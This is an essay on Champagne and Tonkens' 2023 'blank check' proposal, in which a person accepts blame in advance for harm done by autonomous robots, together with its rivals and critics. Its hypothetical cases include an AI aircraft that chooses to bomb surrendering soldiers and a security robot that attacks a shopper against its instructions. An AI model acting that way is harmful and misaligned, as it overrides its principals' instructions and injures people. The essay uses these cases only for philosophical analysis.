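# Champagne and Tonkens' 2023 defense of accepting blame in advance for harm by autonomous robots

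## The responsibility gap and the original blank check proposal

In the ethics of technology, a responsibility gap arises when a machine causes harm and no one can fairly be held morally responsible for it. Philosophers have proposed many ways of closing the gap, and some deny that it exists. One of the stranger proposals is the "blank check", in which a person voluntarily and publicly accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous robot does, before anyone switches it on. In *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, Champagne and Tonkens (2023) argue that this is fairer than four other ways of assigning blame. They use "answerability" to mean that others will blame and punish the person if the robot does wrong, not just expect an explanation. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, philosophers at Kwantlen Polytechnic University and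 Lakehead University in Canada, published the article in *Science and Engineering Ethics* in July 2023.

Champagne and Tonkens first proposed the idea in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2013), as a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that armies should not use autonomous robots at all. The journal *Philosophy & Technology* published the paper online in October 2013 and in print in 2015, and Champagne and Tonkens now cite it by the later year.

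### Sparrow's dilemma

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion about orders. The machine had reasons, though bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when a machine does it.

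Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the killing. Killing people when no one will answer for their deaths treats them "like vermin", and their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. The rules of conduct in war also have to apply to someone. A rule that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians means little if nobody can say who the attacker was. Sparrow grants that every war includes some accidental deaths for which no one is responsible, but he objects to a kind of weapon that typically causes such deaths.

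Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer about the system's limits. A system that learns from experience can also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

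The commanding officer looks like a more promising candidate for blame. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts the risk that shells will land off target, and Sparrow allows that the same reasoning may apply to a weapon that is merely unpredictable. He denies that it applies to a weapon that really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders influence what such a weapon does but don't determine it. The more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to blame the officer.

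The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding someone responsible implies that punishment would be appropriate, and that punishment requires suffering. People could damage or dismantle a robot, but they would not have punished it unless it suffered in a way that could move them to sympathy or remorse. He adds that a robot that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a human soldier would defeat the purpose of building it.

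Champagne and Tonkens restate the responsibility gap as a dilemma in which it is irrational to blame an unfeeling machine and unfair to blame a person who had no part in its decision. Sparrow concludes that deploying autonomous weapons would be unethical. Champagne and Tonkens accept both claims in the dilemma but think he overlooked a solution.

### Autonomy without feeling

In this debate, an "autonomous robot" is a machine that chooses its own ends and can depart from its instructions, but cannot feel pain or pleasure. Choosing the means to an end someone else has set is not enough. The responsibility gap requires both autonomy and the inability to suffer, because users answer for a machine that is only a tool, and people can punish a machine that can suffer. Champagne and Tonkens therefore set aside all the remote-controlled and semiautonomous military robots that existed when they wrote,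 and they call the machine that concerns them "admittedly a speculative idea".

Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*, applying it to the broader class of machines that change their own rules of operation while in use. Ordinarily, he observes, people hold the operator responsible when a machine works as specified and the manufacturer when it does not, because responsibility requires control. Learning machines upset this division. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that failure. The example does not depend on whether the elevator has feelings, and the elevator does not choose its own ends in any demanding sense.

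Champagne and Tonkens cite Matthias for the term but trace the gap to the combination of autonomy and lack of feeling, which is Sparrow's diagnosis. As a result, the blank check addresses a narrower and more hypothetical class of machine, whereas Matthias's gap can arise with fairly simple learning software. Champagne and Tonkens nonetheless now offer the blank check for "all robots".

Champagne and Tonkens argue that proposals to build robots with less autonomy avoid the problem without solving it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, for example, proposed a "responsibility advisor" that would show a commander what responsibility she is taking on before she deploys a lethal system, and Patrick Lin and colleagues suggested giving military robots a "slave morality" that would keep them obedient. Champagne and Tonkens reply that Sparrow's question concerns a robot that can reject its rules, which a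 robot with an unbreakable limit on its choices cannot do. They compare the suggestion to saying that there would be no problem with serial killers if only they were kittens. They object to a proposal to give robots the capacity to suffer because it also replaces the hard case with an easier one. Reprogramming a robot after an atrocity may prevent another, but it leaves no one responsible for the first.

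This seems logically right, but it is less decisive as a guide to policy, because avoiding a problem is often sensible. In their 2023 article, Champagne and Tonkens themselves recommend humbler robots to anyone who finds the blank check too risky. The better reason for facing the hard case comes from Sparrow, who doubts that armies would keep to the limits. Combat is speeding up beyond human reaction times, enemies can jam the link between a weapon and its overseer, and once one country removes the human overseer, others have a strong incentive to do the same.

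### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Champagne and Tonkens begin their 2023 article with a contrasting case, in which a human was at the wheel. On the night of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the driving software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber's design left emergency braking to the human operator, Rafaela Vasquez, who was looking down toward her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as one of the contributing factors.

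Champagne and Tonkens report that Vasquez "was eventually charged with negligent homicide" and then write that "this verdict" brings some closure, but the case was still open and had no verdict when their article came out. About two weeks later, on July 28, 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment without a trial, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Uber faced no criminal charge. In March 2019, a county prosecutor had found "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part (Fortune, 2019).

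The slip barely weakens the argument, which requires only a human whose job was to watch the road. But the case was more complicated than the article suggests. Vasquez's lawyers disputed the claim that she was watching a television show. They said she was looking at a work messaging program and argued that Uber should share the blame. People can disagree about how to divide responsibility even when many humans could be held responsible. News reports also called the car "fully autonomous", but it was not autonomous in the philosophers' sense. It misread what was in front of it and did not adopt any goal of its own.

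### How the blank check works

The 2023 article illustrates the intuition behind the proposal with two scenarios. In the first, a robot you had nothing to do with goes on a killing spree, and a mob decides to blame you. In the second, you activated the robot. People were afraid of it, so to win their support you declared beforehand that you would answer for anything terrible it did. The mob's anger at you is much easier to justify in the second scenario, although you didn't choose or foresee the killings in either case.

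In the original military version, Champagne and Tonkens describe an arrangement that runs roughly as follows.

1. A military has fully autonomous robots available, and the decision to deploy them falls to the highest person in command, such as a president or a general.
2. That person understands that the robots make their own decisions, that they may act immorally, and that no one can meaningfully punish them.
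3. She publicly accepts, ahead of time, the blame or praise for whatever the robots do. This is a nonnegotiable condition of her office and part of the price of its prestige.
4. Her consent must be free. If someone forces her to sign, she is not liable, and the person who forced her arguably is.
5. If a robot then commits an atrocity, she takes the punishment, which might be loss of rank, a fine or imprisonment. No one has to find a causal link between her and the act beyond her prior agreement.

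Under Champagne and Tonkens' proposal, a commander who doubts that the robots will behave acceptably has a strong reason not to deploy them. If no one is willing to accept blame in advance, the robots should not be used in the war. The proposal also lets frontline soldiers record whether they accept a share of the responsibility.

Champagne and Tonkens are somewhat unclear about when the commander signs the blank check. Step 3 makes acceptance a condition of taking office, but they also write as though the commander decides when the question of deployment comes up, and they deny that holding the office would require a willingness to use the robots. The second reading fits their argument better, because a general who had to accept the blame to hold the office, and had no say over whether the robots went into battle, would have given rather weak consent.

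Champagne and Tonkens argue that an agreement can establish responsibility without a causal link, because people create some relations instead of discovering them. Nothing in nature connects the word "chair" to chairs, but the connection exists because speakers treat it as real. Champagne and Tonkens suggest that responsibility can attach to a person in the same way, and that her consent makes this fair.

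Champagne and Tonkens support this with existing practices. Researchers ask patients for informed consent before experiments, and they think some responsibility passes to the person who consents. A ship's captain takes the blame for what her officers do, even when no clear causal chain leads back to her, because she accepted that role when she took the post. Champagne and Tonkens find similar reasoning in the Canadian army's ethics program and in the Nuremberg trials, where commanders bore part of the responsibility for their troops.

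The captain is the closer analogy, since a patient mostly accepts risks to herself, while the signer of a blank check accepts blame for harm to others. But a captain can train and discipline her officers, who can also be punished. The commander of an autonomous robot has much less control over it and no one to share the punishment with.

Sparrow had considered holding the commander responsible but rejected the idea because she might then suffer for decisions she did not control. Champagne and Tonkens respond that he was thinking of others assigning responsibility to her, whereas they have her accept it herself. But signing the blank check gives her no more control over the robot. The proposal therefore depends on whether agreeing in advance makes it fair to punish people for what they do not control. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener has since objected that no declaration can make a faultless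 person blameworthy. In Champagne and Tonkens' defense, the commander did control whether the robot went into action at all.

Champagne and Tonkens do not endorse autonomous weapons. They claim that if a military deploys such robots, someone can willingly accept responsibility for what follows. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept that responsibility in advance. If the officers refused, they think, that might be enough to halt development. A cynic might expect a new volunteer to come forward after every massacre. They reply that people learn from past disasters, and that the alternative may be armies using the robots with no one responsible at all. They more or less concede that the first reply is an optimistic guess about human behavior.

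### What the 2023 article adds

Champagne and Tonkens list four ways they go beyond their original proposal. They compare the blank check with its rivals, which they had previously done only in a passing remark about scapegoating. They give it a technical name, "self-initiated prospective moral answerability for autonomous robot harm". "Self-initiated" means that the person who will answer makes the offer, and "prospective" means that she makes it before any harm is known. They extend the proposal from military robots to all robots, so the signer could be an engineer or a company executive as well as a general. Finally, they take up questions that the first article left open, such as whether a person can answer for a type of harm that no one had thought of. They hold that she can, because the signer agrees to answer for unknown harms.

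The two versions also differ on causation. The 2015 version required no causal link beyond the agreement itself. In the 2023 version, the person who vouches for the robot also activates it, and Champagne and Tonkens argue that this gives her a real, if indirect, connection to the harm, because the robot would never have run if she had not vouched for it.

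## The five ways of assigning blame that the article compares

Champagne and Tonkens claim that the blank check is the best available answer to the responsibility gap, not a perfect one. Their argument therefore depends heavily on which alternatives they list and how fairly they describe them.

### Three questions and five answers

The philosopher Jakob Stenseke had complained that people from different disciplines talk past one another about moral machines, and called for a way to classify their views. Stenseke's own classification was a list, but Champagne and Tonkens prefer a tree of questions.

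In their tree, Champagne and Tonkens first ask whether a human or the robot itself should answer for the harm. They call blaming the robot "pretense", because people would have to act as if it cared about blame. If a human should answer, they ask whether she offers to take responsibility, as in atonement, or others impose it on her, as in vengeance. Finally, they ask whether this happens before or after the harm.

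Suppose a shopping mall uses an autonomous security robot. The robot decides, against its instructions, to knock down a shopper, who breaks her wrist. No one ordered or foresaw the attack. The five stances would apply to this case as follows.

| Stance | Who starts it, and when | Who takes the blame | On what ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretense | The community, afterward | The robot | People treat it as if it could be guilty and could mind the punishment |
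| Framing | Others, before the harm | A guard whom the mall's owners named without asking her | The owners chose her |
| Scapegoating | Others, after the harm | A manager whom an angry crowd settles on | The crowd wants someone to blame |
| Martyrdom | The person herself, after the harm | An engineer who comes forward | She offers |
| Blank check | The person herself, before the harm | The director who switched the robot on | She publicly agreed beforehand to answer for it |

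The names are loaded. Champagne and Tonkens describe framing, scapegoating and martyrdom as variations on mob violence, which is an odd way to describe an engineer's apology. The tree also has no branch for shared blame or for simply compensating the shopper, although they touch on both elsewhere in the article.

### Pretense

The best argument for treating robots as if they were responsible starts from how people treat one another. The usual account of moral agency requires free choice, knowledge of right and wrong, and consciousness. Coeckelbergh (2009) points out in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that no one can check for these inside another person's mind. A court deciding whether a murderer was responsible relies instead on how he appears and behaves, and on a reconstruction of what happened. If appearances are enough for humans, Coeckelbergh argues, they can be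 enough for robots to the extent that the robots resemble humans. He calls this "virtual" responsibility. He doesn't think such judgments are arbitrary, because some reconstructions are better than others.

Coeckelbergh adds that virtual responsibility should lead, if it leads to anything, only to virtual blame and punishment. So his view doesn't close the responsibility gap as Sparrow understood it, because the shopper still can't really blame anyone.

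Champagne and Tonkens also discuss the philosopher David Gunkel, who takes from Emmanuel Lévinas the idea that ethics comes before questions about what things really are. For Lévinas, a human face carries the command not to kill, and people are bound by it before they have a theory of what lies behind the face. People might likewise have to decide how to respond to a robot without first settling what it is. But Gunkel uses the idea to ask whether robots can have rights, which concerns what people owe to robots, not whether a robot can owe anything to the shopper it injured.

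The legal scholar Ryan Abbott is more pragmatic. He grants that punishing an AI can look like hitting a computer when it crashes, but he wants lawyers to weigh the benefits and drawbacks before dismissing it. One possible benefit is that punishing the machine could change how its developers, owners and users behave. Abbott compares AI to corporations, which he considers members of the legal community but not of the moral one.

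Champagne and Tonkens reply that societies are comfortable punishing companies because fines eventually reach humans, who feel the loss. They distinguish outright pretense, in which no human suffers, from mixed schemes, in which some human still does. By that test, Abbott's proposal looks mixed. Outright pretense may be fairly rare, because even the mall would lose an expensive machine if a court ordered it to scrap its robot.

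Champagne and Tonkens mainly object that pretense is selective. A society could "eliminate" illiteracy by acting as if illiterate people weren't people, which would plainly solve nothing. Anyone who sets aside the facts about robots has to explain why facts matter for illiteracy but not for robots. They also argue that people can't claim ignorance about robots as they can about other minds, since humans built the robots. Coeckelbergh could answer that he isn't asking anyone to deny a known fact, only to stop relying on facts that no one can check. That answer is reasonable when a machine's inner life is really in doubt, but it doesn't help with the robots in this debate, which by definition feel nothing.

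The article describes a case from 1386 in which people in Falaise, Normandy, dressed a pig that had harmed infants in a new suit of men's clothes and hanged it in front of a crowd. Champagne and Tonkens accept that animal trials gave communities an outlet for their frustration and an explanation for a tragedy, but they deny that this was justice, especially if the pig's owner went unpunished. The owner presumably lost the pig, but that penalty had no connection with anything the owner had done.

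### Tigard and Champagne on whether blame creates responsibility

Champagne had already argued at greater length against Daniel Tigard, an ethicist then at the Technical University of Munich. In a paper on "artificial moral responsibility", Tigard contrasted the view that people are responsible because others blame and praise them with the view that responsibility is an objective property that good judges detect. He wanted to avoid both extremes, but he thought moral practices were flexible enough to include machines that can learn from anger and praise. He also thought treating some machines as if they were moral subjects could help people stay considerate toward one another.

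Champagne, in *The Mandatory Ontology of Robot Responsibility* (2021), replied that holding someone responsible does not make that person responsible. One of his examples is a woman in Quebec who worked as a nurse for 20 years before health officials discovered that she was an impostor. Even if no one can show that she was incompetent, he argues, it matters that she was not a real nurse. He also imagines a tourist in China whom officials wrongly accuse of spying. State television broadcasts the story, and over a billion people blame the tourist, but the tourist still does not know where the secret briefcase is. Champagne thinks that blaming a robot likewise does not make it responsible, because it lacks the mental states that would make it blameworthy.

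The tourist is a better example than the impostor. The impostor lacked a credential, and credentials exist only because other people confer them, so her case arguably fits Tigard's view at least as well as Champagne's.

In *Artificial Agents in Natural Moral Communities*, Tigard (2021) conceded more than one would expect from the label "pretense", agreeing that AI is not similar enough to humans to bear the same sorts of responsibility. But he maintained that responsibility exists primarily within moral communities, and that these now contain artificial agents. Champagne had written that the objective view has been around too long for anyone to dislodge it easily. Tigard thought this was simply wrong, given the enormous influence of the philosopher P. F. Strawson, whose account of responsibility starts from people's attitudes toward one another. Tigard also took Champagne's remark that once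 a jury has found someone guilty, that person "is (and thus was) guilty", as support for the view that practices create responsibility. This seems uncharitable, since Champagne acknowledges in the next sentence that all human judgments are fallible.

Champagne's position in this exchange may conflict with his own proposal. He holds that no social practice can alter the facts that make blame correct, but the blank check is a social practice meant to make someone responsible for what a robot did. He could reply that the signer's agreement is itself a fact that existed before anyone blamed her. He and Tonkens do compare vouching to marriage, which also needs witnesses and documents. In his commentary on Tigard, however, he says only that the blank check ensures that a human suffers in the end, which doesn't show that she deserves the punishment.

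### Framing and scapegoating

Champagne and Tonkens name no one who defends framing or scapegoating, so these are the easiest alternatives to argue against. Both still have some advantages. If the mall's owners name a guard in advance, the shopper will know whom to blame, and the guard will have time to protest or take precautions. Blaming a manager afterward at least gives the public someone to be angry at.

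The objection is that both choices are arbitrary. No human decided that the robot would attack, so there is no reason to blame this guard or this manager instead of anyone else. Champagne and Tonkens think the guard is wronged by being framed, even if the robot never hurts anyone. They also think framing people undermines trust in the justice system, because no one can know who will be next.

They make an exception for duties that come with a job. If the guard had accepted a position whose rules made her answerable for the robot, the owners would not have framed her. This is sensible, but it makes "self-initiated" a slightly misleading term, because the owners started the arrangement when they wrote the rules and the guard only agreed to it. Her consent seems to matter more than who proposed the arrangement, and it counts for less if she could not afford to turn down the job.

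Ordinary law falls into the same category as the mob, because a court imposes its judgment after the harm and whether or not the defendant agrees. Champagne and Tonkens argue that tacit consent to the law through a social contract doesn't solve this problem, because general consent to society's rules doesn't single out one person to answer for what one robot did. They conclude that without a blank check, a legal system that held someone culpable for the robot's act would be as unjust as a mob.

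That explains why a court should not convict a random manager, but not why ordinary convictions are fair. A burglar didn't volunteer for punishment, and the verdict came after the burglary, yet no one would call the burglar a scapegoat. Scapegoating is unjust because the person blamed has no real connection to the harm. The tree classifies blame by timing and initiative, neither of which shows whether that connection exists.

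The omission matters if the director switches on the mall's robot without agreeing to anything. Champagne and Tonkens say that a moral community cannot permit such "press and runs", and that a person who pushes the button bears "quite a bit of blame". But under their classification, blaming her afterward would count as scapegoating because she never volunteered. If she deserves blame for recklessly activating a dangerous machine, she deserves it because of what she did, whether or not she accepted blame in advance.

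The same problem affects Champagne and Tonkens' claim that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci endorse a blank check. In the quoted passage, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that a car company's manager can be culpable for putting a vehicle on the road while knowing that no one could sufficiently predict its behavior. They don't say that the manager must have agreed to take the blame.

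### Martyrdom

Martyrdom has serious defenders, and their view is less strange than the name suggests. David Enoch, in *Being Responsible, Taking Responsibility, and Penumbral Agency* (2011), distinguishes being responsible from taking responsibility. In the example that Champagne and Tonkens quote, your teenage son commits a crime that harms people and property. You didn't put him up to it, and bad parenting didn't cause it. You could truthfully say that the crime was not yours, but people would think less of you if you said only that and didn't apologize or do something similar.

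Enoch holds that some things lie in the "penumbra" of your agency, between your own actions and events too remote for you to take responsibility for. Examples are the actions of your country and the uncontrolled consequences of what you do. You are responsible for your own actions whether you like it or not. You aren't responsible for things in the penumbra, but you can become responsible for them by an act of will, and sometimes you have a duty to.

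Kiener makes a related argument about AI. By "answerability" he means only a duty to explain and respond to those harmed, without liability to punishment. He begins with the philosopher David Owens's theory of promising. A promise gives its recipient control over what the promiser owes her, because she can insist on it or let the promiser off. Owens thinks promises bind because people have an interest in such control.

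Kiener argues that victims have a similar interest. The injured shopper wants an explanation, and she also wants someone to owe it to her. If an engineer owes her the explanation, she can demand it or waive it, which gives her an active part in what happens next, whereas she can only be grateful for an explanation given out of kindness. Kiener thinks people can also take on the duty after the injury, because her interest is at least as strong then as before. The shopper's interest doesn't create the duty by itself, just as your neighbor's wish that you were obliged to paint his house doesn't oblige you to paint it. But when the harm is severe and no one else can respond meaningfully, taking on the duty may be morally required.

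Champagne and Tonkens reply that Enoch's example works only because everyone already knows who the parent is, and robots have no parents. If a stranger heard about the crime and insisted on showing a parent's remorse, people would find it intrusive and perhaps unhealthy. Champagne and Tonkens think a decent community should refuse such offers, just as it should refuse a well-meaning Hollywood celebrity who volunteers to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur.

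Neither Enoch nor Kiener would accept the celebrity's offer, so it is not a good counterexample. Enoch says that he cannot take responsibility for Thomas Jefferson's slave-owning, even if he announces that he does. Kiener says that only people who were involved in developing or using the system can take responsibility, because they can better explain what happened and because an apology from someone unconnected to the harm might insult the victims. He thinks an offer is worth more the closer the person was to the harm and the more she contributed to it.

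Champagne and Tonkens quote Kiener's restriction later in their article and call it "fine, as far as it goes". They worry that if someone involved had real control over the robot, the robot wasn't autonomous and there was no gap. But Kiener requires only involvement, and he assumes that involvement alone does not make anyone responsible.

Limiting blame to the people involved could still leave a dozen candidates. But there are just as many before anyone switches the robot on, and under the blank check one of them takes the blame because she volunteers. Someone could equally well volunteer afterward.

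In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) accepts that no human may be blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals must take responsibility for it anyway. If a child angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap, people expect the parents to apologize and help clean up, although they didn't pour it. Goetze attributes this to "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's behavior begins. Developers are entangled with their systems because they choose the training data, design the rewards and decide when the training has succeeded. When a system causes harm, they may owe the victims an apology and an explanation, and they may need to change the system or stop working on such systems.

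Goetze also criticizes several other solutions, including professional codes and no-fault legal liability, as arbitrary because they impose new rules instead of building on existing moral practice. Goetze does not target the blank check, but the criticism could apply to it. Champagne and Tonkens can answer that people already vouch for their friends' job applications and their grown children's mortgages.

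Martyrdom is an awkward label for Enoch's and Goetze's views, because a martyr volunteers, while both philosophers think that taking responsibility can be a duty. An engineer who owes the shopper an apology doesn't sacrifice herself by giving one. Goetze adds that others can sometimes demand that a person take responsibility.

A better objection to Kiener's proposal is that people may not volunteer. The blank check requires someone to sign before the robot is activated, whereas after an injury everyone involved may keep quiet. Kiener admits this and suggests that some jobs could require people to accept answerability in advance. Such a requirement is easier to justify when the duty is to explain and apologize than when it might mean prison, but by suggesting it Kiener concedes that accepting answerability in advance is more reliable. Still, the blank check guarantees a person to blame only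 if someone enforces the rule against activating a robot without a signer.

Champagne and Tonkens are also right that accepting responsibility after the harm cannot prevent it. The shopper has a broken wrist whether or not the engineer comes forward. But late acceptance might prevent the next injury, because the duties in Kiener's account can include precautions against a repeat.

Champagne and Tonkens' charge that martyrdom is unjust depends on what the volunteer accepts. It would be unjust to imprison a faultless engineer because she volunteered, but not to let her explain what went wrong and apologize. They say that such an apology falls short of blame and so "wouldn't actually fix anything". That is true only if the shopper attacked by the robot just needs someone to punish. She may also want to know why it attacked her. The director who accepted blame in advance may have no idea, while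 an engineer who never did so could tell her.

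## Whether a person without fault can be blamed because they agreed to it

Suppose a general must decide whether to defend a town with an autonomous weapon. Engineers have tested it for years, she has studied their results, and she has good reason to think it will protect more people than human soldiers could. She publicly accepts the blame for whatever it does and switches it on. The weapon then fires on a crowd of civilians. Under the blank check, a court should punish her. Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that punishing her would be a mistake, because she did nothing wrong and her promise doesn't change that.

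### Kiener's objection

Kiener's case for taking on a duty to explain relies on a "normative power", the ability to change what one owes others just by communicating the intention to do so. He denies that anyone can use this power to become blameworthy.

Kiener defines "fault" as harmful or wrongful conduct, or a failure to act, that has neither a justification nor an excuse. The general was justified if using the weapon was the best option available, and she has an excuse if the weapon had a flaw she could not have known about. Kiener compares her to a truck driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, a well-known example from the philosopher Bernard Williams.

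Kiener argues that if the general was not at fault, blaming her makes no sense, and her declaration doesn't change that, because people don't become worthy of hatred by announcing that they are. But if she had ignored a test in which the weapon fired on civilians, she would deserve blame for ignoring it, and the declaration would be redundant.

Kiener thinks all the main theories of blame require a fault for the blame to respond to. Some philosophers regard blame as a negative moral judgment and others as an emotion such as resentment, while T. M. Scanlon connects it with damage to a relationship. On each theory, blame without fault would be hard to tell apart from sadness or disappointment. Kiener says criminal punishment also requires fault, because a conviction condemns the offender as well as recording what she did.

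A signed declaration is not entirely redundant. A general who ignored a bad test might claim that no one had told her the weapon was unpredictable, and her signature would make that hard to believe. Signing could also give her new duties, such as continuing to test the weapon, and neglecting those duties would be a fault. These are good reasons to require a signature, but they don't help to justify punishing a general who carried out all her duties.

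### Punishment without fault

The law sometimes punishes people without proof of fault, under strict liability. Kiener considers whether this could justify the blank check and gives three reasons to doubt it. Strict liability offenses are mostly minor breaches of regulations, whereas the general would be convicted of a war crime. They usually place the burdens of a dangerous activity on the people who profit from it, but the general is acting for her country. They also usually carry little stigma, unlike a conviction for killing civilians.

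The commander's agreement might make strict liability fairer, since she could have refused. Kiener replies that agreeing gives her little control, because she can't foresee what she will have to answer for and, if acceptance comes with her office, she makes the choice only once. Letting her decide each time would be fairer, but then she might refuse, and no one would be liable for what the weapon did. Kiener concludes that Champagne and Tonkens need to give her more discretion to make liability fair, but less to ensure that someone is liable.

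This second objection is weaker than the first. As long as armies obey the rule against activating a robot without a signer, the general can be completely free to refuse without reopening the responsibility gap, because if she refuses, the weapon stays off and there is no harm for anyone to answer for. But she still can't foresee the harm, and agreeing to risk a war crimes conviction is very different from agreeing to risk a small fine.

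### Whether consent can replace fault

Champagne and Tonkens admit that they depart from the usual view of blame. They quote several philosophers who tie blame to fault. They also quote a psychological model by Bertram Malle and colleagues, in which people who see no agent behind a bad event may feel angry or sad but don't blame anyone. They reply to Kiener that "consensually-accepted indirect fault will do", especially when no other kind of fault is available.

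Champagne and Tonkens begin by weakening the "causality condition", a term from Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, who write on the ethics of military technology. The condition requires a causal connection between a person's decision or action and its effects. Champagne and Tonkens hold that activating the robot is enough of a connection by itself, because the civilians would still be alive if the general had not vouched for the weapon.

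This test includes too many people. Champagne and Tonkens themselves list a financier, a software engineer, a roboticist and many other contributors without whom the robot would not exist. They answer that the person who activates the robot completes the chain. But being the last contributor doesn't make her guilty, and the weapon's final safety inspector might have contributed only a few minutes before her.

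The test can also exclude people who are responsible. Suppose a second general was ready to sign if the first refused. The civilians would have died anyway, but the first general is surely still responsible.

Causation therefore can't explain why the general should take the blame when the engineer should not, so the general's consent has to explain it. If she freely agreed to accept punishment, she can't easily complain that it took her by surprise or that someone picked her at random. But Kiener objects that blaming her would be inaccurate, even if she has no right to complain.

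The article's own example of parents who vouch for their grown children's mortgages illustrates the difference. If a son stops paying, the bank can collect the money from his mother, which is fair because she agreed to it. But no one would say that she had squandered his salary, even if she had signed a contract accepting the blame. People can agree to take on someone else's debt, but it is much less clear that they can take on someone else's guilt.

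Champagne and Tonkens recognize limits to vouching. A person can't become responsible for what the Pope does tomorrow by saying so, because the Pope is already responsible for his own actions. They also imagine a parent who hires a neighbor to babysit after the neighbor promises to be good, and the neighbor then kills the child. No one would try the parent for murder, and they say this is because the neighbor, unlike a robot, can suffer punishment.

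But suppose the neighbor dies before the trial. Then no one is left to punish, just as in the robot case, yet a court still wouldn't try the parent for murder. The parent is innocent because trusting the neighbor was reasonable, and the neighbor's death doesn't change that.

### Knowing that the robot might do harm

A more promising part of the reply concerns what the general knew. Champagne and Tonkens distinguish "unknown-unknowns", which no one could have anticipated, from "known-unknowns", where people know that something might go wrong but not whether it will. They agree that blaming an engineer for an unknown-unknown would be unfair, but argue that anyone who activates an autonomous robot should know that it might cause harm. They compare this person to someone with access to nuclear launch codes, who ought to understand what a launch could lead to. Since the person activating the robot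 can know for certain that the outcome is unpredictable, they say, it makes sense to speak of negligence or undue risk.

If the general released a weapon that no one understood into a crowded town for a small military advantage, she was reckless. That puts her in the same position as the mall director who presses the button without signing anything. The general's recklessness alone justifies blame, so Kiener would call the declaration redundant.

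But knowing about a risk isn't enough to make someone reckless, since every driver knows that driving sometimes kills people. Champagne and Tonkens quote the philosophers Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff as saying that virtually every action carries some risk of serious harm to others. They also write that people who vouch for robots presumably have good reason to believe that the robots will behave acceptably. A person with good reason to believe that may not be reckless, and then there is nothing to blame her for except her promise.

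Champagne and Tonkens might say that the general's promise is enough to make her blameworthy, because she promised a good outcome and didn't just hope for one. But breaking a promise, though often wrong, isn't always blameworthy. A doctor who promises to attend a birth has an excuse if she has a heart attack on the way. Promising something that depends on an uncontrollable machine may be foolish or even dishonest, but then the general's fault is making a rash promise, which is a much smaller wrong than killing civilians.

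Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, whom Champagne and Tonkens claim as allies, also base blame on what a person knew and did. Besides the car company's manager, they mention a commander with "sufficient knowledge and training" who consciously deploys an unpredictable system that then unlawfully kills civilians. Calling her culpable is an ordinary judgment of fault, and it supports Kiener at least as much as it supports the blank check. Champagne and Tonkens seem to notice the difference, because they immediately add that the assignment of responsibility must be voluntary and made in advance.

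### Moral luck

Champagne and Tonkens also stress that signing doesn't make anyone blameworthy right away. If the robot never does wrong, no one will blame the signer, just as no one may ever cash a blank check.

This avoids the absurd result that the general is guilty as soon as she signs, but it makes punishment depend heavily on luck. Two generals could test identical weapons with equal care and sign identical declarations. If one weapon protects its town and the other kills civilians, only the second general goes to prison, although both acted in the same way.

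Champagne and Tonkens concede that this involves "an element of moral luck", meaning that how much blame people receive depends partly on things they don't control. They reply, correctly, that the decision to vouch was not a matter of luck. But both generals vouched, so that decision can't explain why only one deserves prison. Champagne and Tonkens also quote the philosopher Susan Wolf's remark that "equal recklessness deserves equal blame", which seems to imply that the two generals should receive the same treatment.

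The law does allow luck to affect how severely people are punished. A drunk driver who kills a pedestrian usually gets a longer sentence than one who reaches home safely, but both did something wrong. For the two careful generals, luck alone would determine whether each was innocent or guilty of a war crime.

### Whether the signer has a free choice

If blame depends so heavily on consent, it matters how free that consent is. The 2015 version of the argument tied acceptance to high office, but in 2023 Champagne and Tonkens emphasize that nobody has to sign, since a person can leave the robot off or use a less autonomous one. This is an improvement, although a general whose government expects her to use the weapon may not feel free to refuse.

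Taddeo and Blanchard object to the version that ties accepting blame to holding an office. They say it assigns responsibility only "nominally", because it identifies people by their rank more than by what they intended, decided or did, and it risks making them scapegoats. They want "meaningful" responsibility, which must be justified and fair, and which requires the person to accept any blame or praise as a judgment of her own character, not just as part of her job.

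Champagne and Tonkens answer that moral practices can change, so people may come to see blank checks as natural. This reply fits poorly with their own objection to pretense. They could have given a better answer by pointing out that in the 2023 version the signer also activates the robot, so her responsibility is based on a decision she made as well as on her rank.

Taddeo and Blanchard call their own proposal the "moral gambit". A person who takes the gambit designs, develops or uses an unpredictable weapon, hoping that nothing unforeseen will happen but voluntarily accepting responsibility if something does. No superior can order her to take it, and it can't come with a job. Her acceptance covers a specific operation, so she would have to decide again for the next one. Taddeo and Blanchard also want armed forces to help her make an informed choice, for example by buying systems whose workings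 people can understand, training her in the technology and keeping records of how engineers developed it.

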